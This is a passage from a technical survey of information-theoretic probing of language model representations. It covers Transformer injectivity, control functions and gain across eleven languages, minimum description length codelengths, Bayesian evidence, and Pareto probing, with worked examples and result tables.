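That makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it, because a network's vectors aren't random draws. A network that outputs zeros for every input works in the same uncountable space, yet all its vectors are identical. The argument also assumes infinitely precise numbers, as Pimentel and colleagues say in a footnote. A computer can store only finitely many different vectors, so with infinitely many sentences, some must share a vector.

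Five years later, *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gave a proper proof for the kind of model in use today, decoder-only Transformers, which process text from left to right. The proof covers prompts up to some fixed length. For any two different prompts, the distance between their final vectors is a function of the network's weights. The network's components are smooth enough (technically, real-analytic) that this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights for which the two vectors differ. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of making the vectors coincide. The paper also shows that a finite number of ordinary gradient descent steps can't move the weights into the set where they do.

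They also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-word vectors of every pair among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any of the models, which included GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 8B. Their inversion algorithm rebuilds a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, trying candidates until the network's vector matches the observed one. Given the vectors for all positions at one layer of the smallest GPT-2, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, taking about 28 seconds each.

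Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, points out that the theorem needs a finite set of prompts and real-valued weights, and that it may fail when training involves clipping or low-precision updates. He found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with the vectors rounded to 8 bits, but rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers. The evidence for BERT is indirect, since the theorem covers decoder-only models and BERT isn't one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which needs injectivity for a result about causal abstraction, proves it for Transformers with random weights but not for trained ones. There is no obvious reason why a trained BERT would be an exception.

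The conclusion also changes for left-to-right models. A word's vector has the same information as the text up to and including that word, rather than the whole sentence, because it depends only on that text. In "Soon she was running the office", the vector for "Soon" can't contain the fact that its parent is "running", because "running" comes later.

Nikolaou and colleagues see their theorem as a sound foundation for probing: "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing". Pimentel and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same property, that a probe's success is no evidence that training put the information there. Both inferences are correct if the information is always there.

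A representation can also contain information in a form that is hard to extract. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest vectors among the 100,000 prompts were only 0.001 apart. That is enough for the theorem, but a probe would need a great many examples to learn distinctions that fine. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of inversion on GPT-2, similarly describes a problem with a single correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently.

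### Control functions and gain

Since the total is the same for every encoder, Pimentel and colleagues compare the representation with a reduced version of itself. A *control function*, c, takes the representation and discards some of what it contains. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks keep the vectors and replace the labels, whereas a control function keeps the labels and replaces the vectors. (Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the design of control tasks, in particular the penalty it puts on memorisation.)

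Their control functions reduce a vector to the identity of its word. If all vectors are distinct, some function recovers the word type from the vector, and a second function then looks up one fixed vector for that type. "Love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". BERT gives it a different vector in each sentence, but after the control function the two are the same. The *gain* is the information that this reduction loses:

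G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

The two H(T) terms cancel, so the gain is the uncertainty about T left after seeing the reduced vector minus the uncertainty left after seeing the full one. By the data processing inequality, the gain can't be negative.

With perfect probes, the gain measures how much the sentence adds to the word in predicting its tag, which is a property of the language. Suppose one word in ten is like "run", a noun half the time and a verb the other half, and all other words have only one possible tag. Someone who knows the word but not its sentence has 1 bit of uncertainty for a tenth of the words, or 0.1 bits on average. If the sentence always determines the tag, the gain is 0.1 bits for every network whose vectors are distinct. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect probe gives insight into language but none into the representations.

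### The test on eleven languages

They estimated the gain anyway, using multilingual BERT and annotated text in eleven languages from Universal Dependencies, which has a smaller tag set than the Penn Treebank. The probes were MLPs with randomly chosen numbers of layers, hidden sizes and dropout rates. For each estimate they trained 50 probes, kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and reported its cross-entropy on the test data.

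They used two main controls. The first replaces each word with its vector from fastText, an older method that learns one vector per word type from large amounts of text. The second, "one-hot", gives each word type an arbitrary code and lets the probe learn a vector for it from scratch. These are the results for part-of-speech tagging, in bits, ordered by the gain over fastText. Because of rounding, some gains differ by 0.01 from the result of subtracting the figures shown.

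| Language | Training words | H(T) | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
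| Telugu | 5,082 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.51 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.52 |

In English, a word's tag has an entropy H(T) of 3.61 bits. A probe given BERT's vector leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the tag, and a probe given the fastText vector leaves 0.39. BERT's gain over fastText is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of H(T). BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% of H(T) in each of those five.

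Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most of the information needed to tag a word is in the word itself, and that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of what a network gets from context. Guessing each word's most frequent tag gives 90% accuracy, which is consistent with this conclusion.

They repeated the experiment with dependency labels, where context should matter more. The probe receives the vectors of a word and its parent and predicts the relation between them, such as subject or object. BERT beat fastText in every language, but the gain was at most about 12% of H(T), which it reached in English, and was below 5% in five languages. In English, the total uncertainty was 4.48 bits, of which 1.00 remained given fastText and 0.45 given BERT.

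They describe this as not much more information than a simple baseline provides. That seems too pessimistic, because the percentage is a share of the total uncertainty, most of which any word vector removes. BERT removes 55% of the 1.00 bits of uncertainty that fastText leaves. It raises accuracy on the English dependency labels from 78% to 91%, eliminating more than half of the errors, and on English tagging from 90% to 95%.

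### Why some gains came out negative

Theory says that the gain can't be negative, and six of the eleven part-of-speech estimates are at or below zero. The theorem is about true information, and the table reports what trained probes achieved. Each cross-entropy is too high by its own probe's divergence D, so

estimated gain = true gain + D(control probe) − D(BERT probe)

The estimate is negative when the BERT probe's divergence from its ideal exceeds the control probe's by more than the true gain. In Turkish, where the estimate was −0.13, the BERT probe's divergence must have been at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's, leaving aside sampling error in the test data.

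To match the fastText probe, the BERT probe could in principle identify the word, reproduce its fastText vector and then do what the fastText probe does. But it would have to learn to do this from the annotated text, which for Turkish means fewer than 38,000 words. Pimentel and colleagues give essentially this explanation. They say that functions that exist in theory may be very hard to learn from a finite training set.

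The one-hot results show the same effect, although it is harder to notice because all the gains are positive. A one-hot code identifies the word exactly, so it holds at least as much information about the tag as the word's fastText vector. Yet the one-hot probe left more uncertainty about the tag than the fastText probe in all eleven languages. The one-hot probe can only guess at words that were missing from its training data, while a fastText vector still carries some information about how such a word behaves.

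This weakens the case for the best available probe exactly where researchers would want to use it. For a single representation, a better probe always brings the estimate closer to the truth. The gain, however, is the difference between two estimates. Improving the BERT probe raises the estimated gain and improving the control probe lowers it, so the estimate may be too high or too low. The true gain lies between the estimate minus D(control probe) and the estimate plus D(BERT probe), but nobody can compute either divergence. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that the error is small when both probes fit their data about equally well, but there's no direct way to check this. Czech's gain of 0.02 and Indonesian's −0.03 are therefore hard to tell apart. Marathi's 0.14 is also less certain than it looks, because the test set had only 412 words.

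### Ease of extraction

Each of these difficulties points to ease of extraction, which mutual information doesn't measure. An untrained network and BERT may hold the same information about syntax, but Zhang and Bowman's experiment showed that extracting it from the untrained network takes far more examples. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers who prefer simple probes already thought of BERT as making the syntactic information in a sentence easier to extract, not as adding to it. They end by urging the field to study *ease of extraction* instead of the size of the probe or the amount of information.

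They don't define it, and they warn that it is harder to define than it looks. Counting the layers of an MLP doesn't work, because an MLP with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough hidden units. They knew of no attempt to define it, except possibly usable information, which *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) had just introduced.

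Others took the theorem as a reason to abandon the premise. *Conditional probing* (2021) concludes that the goal of probing isn't to estimate mutual information. Pimentel, the first author of the 2020 paper, also came to see its analysis as incomplete. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), Pimentel and Cotterell write that it had covered only the limit of unlimited data, where there is no point in using a pre-trained network at all.

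Work on current models still reflects the older worry about powerful probes. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) uses linear probes in its main experiments because a nonlinear probe might solve the task independently. In preliminary tests on models such as LLaMA2-7B, nonlinear probes raised accuracy without changing the conclusions. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses two-layer MLPs, which can in principle extract whatever a linear probe can, but warns that they may fit mappings that the language model itself doesn't implement. That objection doesn't apply if the only goal is to know I(T;R), but few people who train probes want only that.

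Pimentel and colleagues hint at one way to measure ease of extraction. They suggest that a better representation should make its probe easier to learn, so the probe needs less data to reach a given performance.

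## Third view: measure how much effort the decoding takes

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure this kind of ease. They replace a probe's accuracy with its *codelength*, the number of bits it takes to transmit all the labels to someone who already has the representations. This total includes the bits needed to convey the probe. If the labels follow from the representations by a simple rule, the rule takes few bits to send and the labels then need few more. If they follow only by a complicated rule, or a long list of exceptions, the rule takes up much of the message.

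The proposal applies the *minimum description length* principle, which Rissanen introduced in 1978. Under this principle, the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the model and whatever it leaves unexplained.

### Why the probe has to be part of the message

Imagine a sender who has every representation with its label, and a receiver who has only the representations. Suppose first that both have the same trained probe. For each word, the probe gives every possible label a probability, and the two can agree on a code in which a label with probability q takes log₂(1/q) bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives the standard argument that any probability distribution defines such a code, to within one bit. The total over the dataset equals the probe's cross-entropy multiplied by the number of labels in the dataset. Without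 a probe, the sender can use the *uniform code*, which treats all K possible labels as equally likely and uses log₂ K bits for each label sent.

The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the sender has to transmit it as well. If the probe didn't count towards the message's length, an expressive probe that had memorised every label would shrink the message to almost nothing. Voita and Titov consider two ways of transmitting the probe.

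The mutual information between representations and labels is still an upper limit on how many bits a probe can save on average, compared with a code that uses only the label frequencies. But two representations with the same mutual information can have very different codelengths, because one may need a much more complex probe than the other.

### The variational code

The direct way is to send the weights first and the labels afterwards. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a *prior* α, a probability distribution over weights, and on a precision ε to which they round each weight. The prior gives a rounded set of m weights θ a probability of about α(θ)ε^m, so the whole message takes

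log₂(1/(α(θ)ε^m)) + Σ log₂(1/p_θ(y_i|x_i))

bits, where x_i is a representation, y_i its label and p_θ the probe's probability for that label. This is far too expensive for a large probe. On ELMo, an MLP-2 probe with 1,000 units in each hidden layer has about 2 million weights. At 16 bits each they would take 33 million bits, while the uniform code for all the training labels in the Penn Treebank takes little more than 5 million.

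The *variational code* avoids most of that cost because it doesn't need exact weights. Training produces a distribution β over the weights, which is broad for a weight whose exact value hardly matters and narrow for one whose value does. The sender uses a string of spare random bits to draw one set of weights from β, and sends it under the prior. Once the receiver has decoded the labels, he has all the data that the sender had. He can repeat the training, obtain β and work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits could have carried another message, so they count as a refund of log₂(1/(β(θ)ε^m)) bits. The net cost of the weights is

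log₂(1/(α(θ)ε^m)) − log₂(1/(β(θ)ε^m)) = log₂(β(θ)/α(θ))

and the precision has cancelled out. The average of this quantity over β is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between β and α, the same measure that gave the error of a probe's information estimate. The codelength is then

L_var = KL(β‖α) + average over β of Σ log₂(1/p_θ(y_i|x_i))

Training the probe minimizes this sum, so narrowing a weight's distribution is worthwhile only if it saves more bits elsewhere in the sum than it adds. Suppose a weight's prior is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Narrowing it to a bell curve around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 3.3 bits. With a standard deviation of 0.5 it adds 1.2 bits, and a weight that keeps its prior distribution adds none. Voita and Titov chose priors that favour sparse probes, so training also removes hidden units that save fewer bits than they add.

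### The online code

With the *online code*, the sender transmits the labels in blocks, and the receiver trains its own copy of the probe instead of being sent the weights. Sender and receiver first agree on a type of probe, its random starting weights and its training procedure. The sender transmits the first block with the uniform code, and both train the probe on it. They end up with identical probes because they started from the same weights and followed the same procedure. The sender uses this probe to encode the second block, both retrain on the two blocks together, and they continue this way until all the labels are sent.

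If the blocks end at the labels numbered t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L_online = t₁ log₂ K + Σ_i [bits for labels t_i + 1 to t_{i+1} under the probe trained on labels 1 to t_i]

Suppose there are 64 labels from four classes, in blocks of 4, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The table compares labels that follow a simple rule with labels that are close to arbitrary. All the numbers are invented.

| Labels in block | Labels the probe has trained on | Simple rule: bits per label | Simple rule: bits for block | Nearly arbitrary: bits per label | Nearly arbitrary: bits for block |
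|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 14.4 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 24.0 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 32.0 |
| **Total: 64** | | | **23.2** | | **86.4** |

The uniform code takes 128 bits. Dividing it by the codelength gives the *compression*, which is 5.5 for the simple rule and 1.5 for the nearly arbitrary labels.

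Suppose that both probes, after training on all 64 labels, fit them equally well, at 0.1 bits per label or 6.4 bits in total. Their final fit then doesn't distinguish the two cases. Voita and Titov count the rest of the online codelength, 16.8 bits in one case and 80 in the other, as the codelength of the probe itself.

They point out that earlier researchers had adjusted probe size and the amount of training data by hand. Hewitt and Liang made their probes smaller, and the variational code is longer when the probe has to be larger. Zhang and Bowman cut the probe's training data, and the online code is longer when the probe needs a lot of it. In the two-bit example, the MLP probe had the same accuracy on both networks, but its codelength can differ, since copying an answer should take fewer examples and fewer precise weights than computing one.

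### Real and random labels on ELMo

To test the measure, Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo. Their main probe was the MLP-2 with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, which had shown poor selectivity. They included layer 0, ELMo's context-free word vectors, and measured accuracy on test data. The online code sent the training labels in eleven blocks. The first block covered 0.1% of the data, each later block roughly doubled the total sent, and the last contained half of all the labels. Codelengths are in thousands of bits (kbits).

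| Layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Variational code: real | Variational code: control | Online code: real | Online code: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags, but the random labels take many more bits to send. The accuracy is higher because a context-free vector identifies the word, which determines the control label but not always the real tag. The codelength is longer because the probe first has to learn thousands of unrelated labels. Voita and Titov say that codelength is right here and accuracy is wrong, but the probe does predict the random labels better.

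Voita and Titov also describe the control codes as at least twice as long as the real ones, but in their table this is true only at layers 1 and 2, where the control codes are more than five times as long. At layer 0 they are 1.6 times as long with the variational code and 1.7 times with the online code.

The variational code removes unneeded units, so the pruned probes give a picture of where the bits went. Each probe began with 1,024 input numbers and two hidden layers of 1,000 units. These are the sizes that remained:

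| Layer | Real task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406–33–49 | 427–214–137 |
| 1 | 664–55–35 | 824–272–260 |
| 2 | 750–75–41 | 815–308–481 |

On layer 1, the probe for real tags kept about 40,000 of its 2 million weights, while the probe for random labels kept about 307,000. The variational code finds a small probe without the search over probe sizes that Hewitt and Liang needed, and it also prunes the inputs.

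### How far codelength depends on the probe

One motive for the method was to spare researchers from tuning the probe's settings. Voita and Titov tested MLP-1 and MLP-2 probes, each with 1,000, 500, 250, 100 or 50 hidden units, for ten settings in all. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight settings and higher on the real task only with 50 hidden units. Codelength was shorter for the real task in all ten.

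The codelength of the real tags also hardly changed, ranging from 159 to 163 kbits with the variational code and from 163 to 173 with the online code. The control codelength varied much more. At layer 0 it ranged from 254 to 336 kbits with the variational code and from 275 to 438 with the online code, and the smallest probes had the longest codes. The control task therefore had the longer code in every setting, but the size of the gap depended on the setting. None of the ten probes was linear, so the experiment doesn't show whether codelength would be equally stable between linear probes and MLPs.

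Codelength also ranked two ELMo layers consistently on part-of-speech tagging, while their ranking by accuracy changed with the random seed. With one seed the probe scored 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2, and with another it scored 97.38% and 97.48%. Layer 1 had a clearly shorter codelength with all five seeds, so by this measure it is the better layer for the task.

Selectivity ranked the layers in the opposite order, which Hewitt and Liang attributed to word identity being easier to access on the first layer. Codelength can't test that explanation, because a probe that predicts tags from word identity also gets a shorter code. The codelength result does show that real tags are easier to learn from the first layer, whatever the reason.

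### Trained and untrained networks

Mutual information can't distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, but codelength should. Voita and Titov tested this on seven tasks by comparing ELMo with a copy that had random matrices in place of all the weights above layer 0.

Besides tagging, the tasks were labelling phrases, labelling the relation between a word and its parent, recognizing named entities, labelling semantic roles (who did what to whom), deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference), and classifying the relation between two nouns. The table gives accuracy and codelength (in kbits) for layer 1 of each network, with layer 0 for comparison.

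| Task | Accuracy: untrained | Accuracy: trained | Variational: layer 0 | Variational: untrained | Variational: trained | Online: layer 0 | Online: untrained | Online: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 95.7 | 97.8 | 483 | 273 | 209 | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Phrases | 77.6 | 86.4 | 1,181 | 877 | 603 | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependency labels | 90.3 | 94.0 | 158 | 103 | 80 | 175 | 106 | 74 |
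| Named entities | 93.5 | 95.0 | 40 | 34 | 27 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic roles | 84.4 | 91.9 | 411 | 306 | 228 | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Coreference | 90.7 | 92.9 | 57.4 | 54.5 | 50.3 | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Noun relations | 69.1 | 75.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

On layer 1, the trained network has a shorter code than the random network in every task. Voita and Titov report that codelengths are larger for the random network, but their layer 2 results include an exception. In coreference, the variational code is 56.8 kbits for the trained network and 54.3 for the random one. The online code is still shorter for the trained network (55 kbits against 65), and the standard probe is still more accurate on it (92.2% against 90.4%). The variational probe was slightly more accurate on the random network (90.45% against 90.29%), so the exception probably comes from how that probe trained.

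The table is also weaker evidence for codelength than the order of its numbers suggests. In part-of-speech tagging, the untrained layer achieves 77% of the trained layer's reduction in variational codelength relative to layer 0, 62% of its reduction in online codelength, and 68% of its gain in accuracy. On this task, codelength therefore distinguishes the trained network from the untrained one only about as well as accuracy does.

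The two codes can also disagree about how much a random layer reduces code length compared with a trained one. For phrases, the random layer achieves 53% of the trained layer's reduction with the variational code but 12% with the online code. For semantic roles, the figures are 57% and 9%. The codes agree about which representation is better in nearly every case, but they are less reliable for measuring how much better it is. Voita and Titov found the general agreement surprising because *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) had reported that variational codes compress much worse than online ones.

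### The choice of prior

The variational code replaces one choice by the researcher with another, the choice of prior. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object in *Pareto Probing* that the result will always depend on the prior, and that one can "hack" the prior to favour some probes over others. The weight that took 3.3 bits to encode under a prior with a standard deviation of 1 takes 5.9 bits if the standard deviation is 10. In an extreme case, a prior could give a probability of one half to the exact weights of one trained tagger, which would then take a single bit to send, even if it had a billion weights.

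No one would choose that prior in good faith, but the example shows that "simple" means "probable under the prior". The online code has no explicit prior over weights, but the probe's design, starting weights and training procedure play the same role, since together they determine what the probe learns quickly.

The same paper proposes reporting accuracy and complexity side by side, and some of its complexity measures need no prior. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) instead keeps the prior, makes it part of what the researcher compares, and uses the data to choose among several priors.

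### Bayesian evidence as a score

Immer and colleagues score a representation together with a type of probe by the *evidence*, the probability that the pair gave to the observed labels before any training:

p(labels | representations) = ∫ p_θ(labels | representations) α(θ) dθ

The Bayesian evidence for a probe type is its average fit over all possible weights, weighted by their prior probability. The 64 labels in the worked example have 4^64, or 2^128, possible arrangements. A probe type that produces all of them equally readily gives each a probability of 2^−128. One that spreads its probability evenly over only 1,024 arrangements gives each of them 2^−10, so its evidence is much higher if the true arrangement is among them. A probe type that is too simple to produce the true arrangement gives it almost no probability. The evidence is highest for a probe type that is just flexible enough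 to produce the true arrangement.

The two codes approximate this number. By the chain rule of probability, the evidence is the product of the probabilities of each label given all the earlier ones, so sending labels one at a time with a learner that updates by Bayes' rule takes exactly log₂(1/evidence) bits. The variational code takes that many bits plus the divergence between β and the posterior, which is the true distribution of the weights given the labels. This follows from replacing α(θ)p_θ(labels) in the formula for L_var with the posterior multiplied by the evidence. The variational codelength is therefore never shorter than the ideal one, and it gets longer as β diverges from the posterior.

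The experiments covered 28 tasks: part of speech, tense, number, case and dependency labels in up to six languages, and four English tasks on whole sentences or passages, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. For each representation, the method chose among linear, MLP-1 and MLP-2 probes and tuned the weight decay, which acts as a prior that favours small weights. Choosing the probe this way answers part of the objection about priors, although the researcher still decides which probes to include. Transmitting the choice among the three architectures would add only 1.6 bits to the message.

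On the tasks about words and dependencies, the best probe for most representations was nonlinear, which counts against choosing a linear probe by default for its simplicity. Even linear probes were sometimes too flexible. On part-of-speech tagging in German with BERT, a linear probe with weak regularization fitted its training data much better than its test data and had lower evidence than a more strongly regularized probe.

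BERT had higher evidence than fastText for dependency labels in every language and for case in every language but Turkish. FastText had higher evidence for tense and for all the word-level tasks in Turkish. Immer and colleagues attribute the Turkish result to fastText building word vectors from pieces of words, which suits a language that forms words by adding suffixes. In the eleven-language test, a similar Turkish result appeared as a negative gain. Evidence allows a consistent interpretation of it, that the tags are easier to learn from fastText, whatever the two representations contain.

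Immer and colleagues also report that random representations never beat trained ones. This is a weak test, because they gave every word token a fresh random vector, which contains no information about the word. An untrained network's vectors preserve nearly everything in the sentence, so Voita and Titov's comparison with untrained networks on seven tasks is a much harder test of the same point.

### Codelength changes with the amount of data

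Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, raise a different difficulty. They plot a probe's cross-entropy loss on new data against the number of labels it trained on. A conventional probing experiment measures the height of this curve at one dataset size. Mutual information corresponds to its height with unlimited data and an ideal probe. The online codelength is the area under the curve up to the number of labels sent, so sending more labels may change the researcher's conclusion.

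Their theoretical example generalizes XOR. Each input is a string of d random bits, and the label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in some fixed subset are 1. One representation is the raw string, and another is a single bit that gives the correct label, say, nine times in ten. With the single bit, encoding each label takes 0.47 bits, however many examples the learner has seen. With the raw string, the learner cannot predict the labels better than chance until it has seen about d independent examples. It can then solve for the subset, and later labels need no more bits. An ideal learner would use d bits in all. For strings of 100 bits, the single bit therefore gives the shorter code up to about 213 labels, and the raw string does beyond that.

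Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in ELMo on the part-of-speech task, using Voita and Titov's probe settings. They report their figures in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Labels available | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Codelength | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | Loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Codelength | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
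| 474,838 | Surplus description length | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| 474,838 | Sample complexity | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Layer 0 has the shortest code with 461 labels but by far the longest with 474,838. Layer 1 has the lowest loss at both sizes, though by only a small margin at the smaller one. On images of handwritten digits, the representation with the lowest loss changed between 60 and 31,936 examples, and so did the one with the shortest code.

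The last two rows are their alternatives, and both begin with a target loss, ε, that counts as having solved the task. It was 0.1 nats here. The *sample complexity* is the smallest number of labels with which the probe reaches the target. The *surplus description length* adds up only the part of the loss above the target:

SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

where L(i) is the expected loss after training on i labels. Once the loss is below ε, further labels add nothing, so the total stops growing. Ordinary codelength grows without limit whenever some uncertainty about the labels remains.

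If the target in the worked example with 64 labels is 0.25 bits per label, the probe for the simple rule reaches it after 16 labels, with a surplus of 7 + 3 + 2 = 12 bits. The probe for the nearly arbitrary labels hasn't reached it after 32, so we know only that its sample complexity is over 32 and its surplus is at least 70.4 bits. Whitney and colleagues count such lower bounds as an advantage, since accuracy and codelength always produce a ranking, even when there is too little data to justify one.

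A researcher has to choose the target loss ε instead of the dataset size, and that choice can also reverse a ranking. In the parity example, the noisy bit ranks higher if the target is above 0.47 bits, because it reaches the target at once, but the raw string ranks higher if the target is lower, because the noisy bit never reaches it. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw data and using its loss as the target. They concede that all of these measures, including their own, depend on the type of probe and its settings.

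### Codelength in recent work

Researchers still use the online code, mostly as a replacement for accuracy. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) measures how well models of word formation in several languages encode the phonological features of sounds. It reports compression because a probe may be accurate even with random labels or on untrained representations. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses codelength because conventional results depend heavily on the probe's settings. Voita and Titov gave both reasons in 2020. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) also describes a probe of this kind. A study that reports codelength instead of accuracy can't show where the two would disagree on a newer model, and the direct comparison on ELMo remains the main evidence that they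 do.

The two papers also define "compression" differently. The phonology paper divides the uniform codelength by the online codelength, as Voita and Titov do, so higher is better. The paper on gender uses the inverse ratio, so lower is better.

The phonology paper divides by the uniform code length to make datasets of different sizes comparable. Whitney and colleagues' argument suggests that this only partly works. In the worked example, the sender who stops after 16 labels has used 16 bits where the uniform code would take 32, a compression of 2.0. After 64 labels, with the same probe and rule, the compression is 5.5. A language with more annotated words could therefore appear to have better representations because the extra bits used early in learning are spread over more labels.

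Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, adapt the measure to the fine-tuning of language models, in which training changes the network's own weights. They want to know whether fine-tuning brings out a capability that the model already had or teaches it a new one, which resembles the question of whether a probe reads a property or learns it. Accuracy, loss curves and codelength, they argue, don't cleanly separate the two cases. Their *excess description length* is

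EDL = L_online − n × (loss of the final model on new data)

where n is the number of training labels. It differs from surplus description length in using the loss that the model actually achieved, which a researcher can measure, instead of the best achievable loss, which is usually unknown.

This changes the result for labels unrelated to the inputs. With four equally likely classes, 64 such labels take about 128 bits to send. A model that memorises them fits its training data perfectly, so Voita and Titov's way of splitting the code would assign all 128 bits to the model. The excess counts only what carries over to new data. The model still needs at least 2 bits per label there, so the excess is close to zero, as Donoway and colleagues show with a toy model.

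Hewitt and Liang's control labels carry over to new sentences, so a probe that memorised them would have a large excess description length, even though the network never learned those labels.

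## Fourth view: report accuracy and complexity together

The objection that a researcher can "hack" the prior came from Pimentel and colleagues in *Pareto Probing*. They propose training many probes of different complexity on each representation and reporting how accuracy changes with complexity, instead of looking for a single best probe. Earlier in the same year, three of the four researchers had co-written the paper that recommended the most accurate probe available.

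### Why neither criterion works alone

If probes are judged only by accuracy, the earlier theorem applies, and the best probe describes the language rather than the network. Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing makes no sense under that rule.

Judging representations only by how well the simplest probes do also gives strange results. Among very simple linear probes, the most accurate used the one-hot code, which identifies only the word type. By this standard, a list of words would encode more grammar than BERT, a conclusion the paper calls nonsensical.

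This happens because a word's identity usually determines its part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues measured this with a most-frequent-tag baseline, a dictionary that gives each word its most common tag in the training data. It was right for 86% of test words in English, 87% in Finnish, 86% in Basque, 83% in Turkish and 72% in Marathi. A very simple probe can't use much beyond the word's identity, and a one-hot code provides exactly that. BERT's vector for "office" mixes the word's identity with information about the rest of the sentence, and a probe with little capacity has to use some of that capacity to separate the two.

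### The Pareto frontier

A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe in the comparison is both simpler and more accurate. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of all such probes. Suppose a researcher trains three probes on one representation and measures complexity on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Probe | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.85 |

Probe B is simpler and more accurate than C, so C is not on the frontier. A is simpler than B but less accurate, so both A and B are on the frontier.

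The *Pareto hypervolume* summarizes the frontier in one number. It is the area under the step curve that shows, for each complexity budget, the best accuracy of any probe within that budget. Here the best accuracy is 0 for budgets below 0.2, 0.60 from 0.2 to 0.5, and 0.90 from 0.5 to 1, so the area is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.63. The complexity scale needs an upper limit, because otherwise the area would grow without bound.

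Suppose that a second representation has one probe, with complexity 0.1 and accuracy 0.70. Its hypervolume is 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63, the same as the first's. The second representation is better for small complexity budgets and the first for large ones, but their equal hypervolumes don't show this. The comparison also depends on where the complexity scale ends. If it ended at 0.5, the first representation's hypervolume would be 0.18 and the second's would be 0.28. Pimentel and colleagues say that researchers should not report hypervolumes without the curves.

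### Ways to measure complexity

For linear probes, the paper uses two measures of the weight matrix W. Both depend on its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions. The *rank* is the number of singular values that are not zero. The *nuclear norm* is their sum. For each combination of language, representation and task, the researchers trained 50 probes with a limit on the rank and 50 that minimized

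cross-entropy + λ × (nuclear norm of W)

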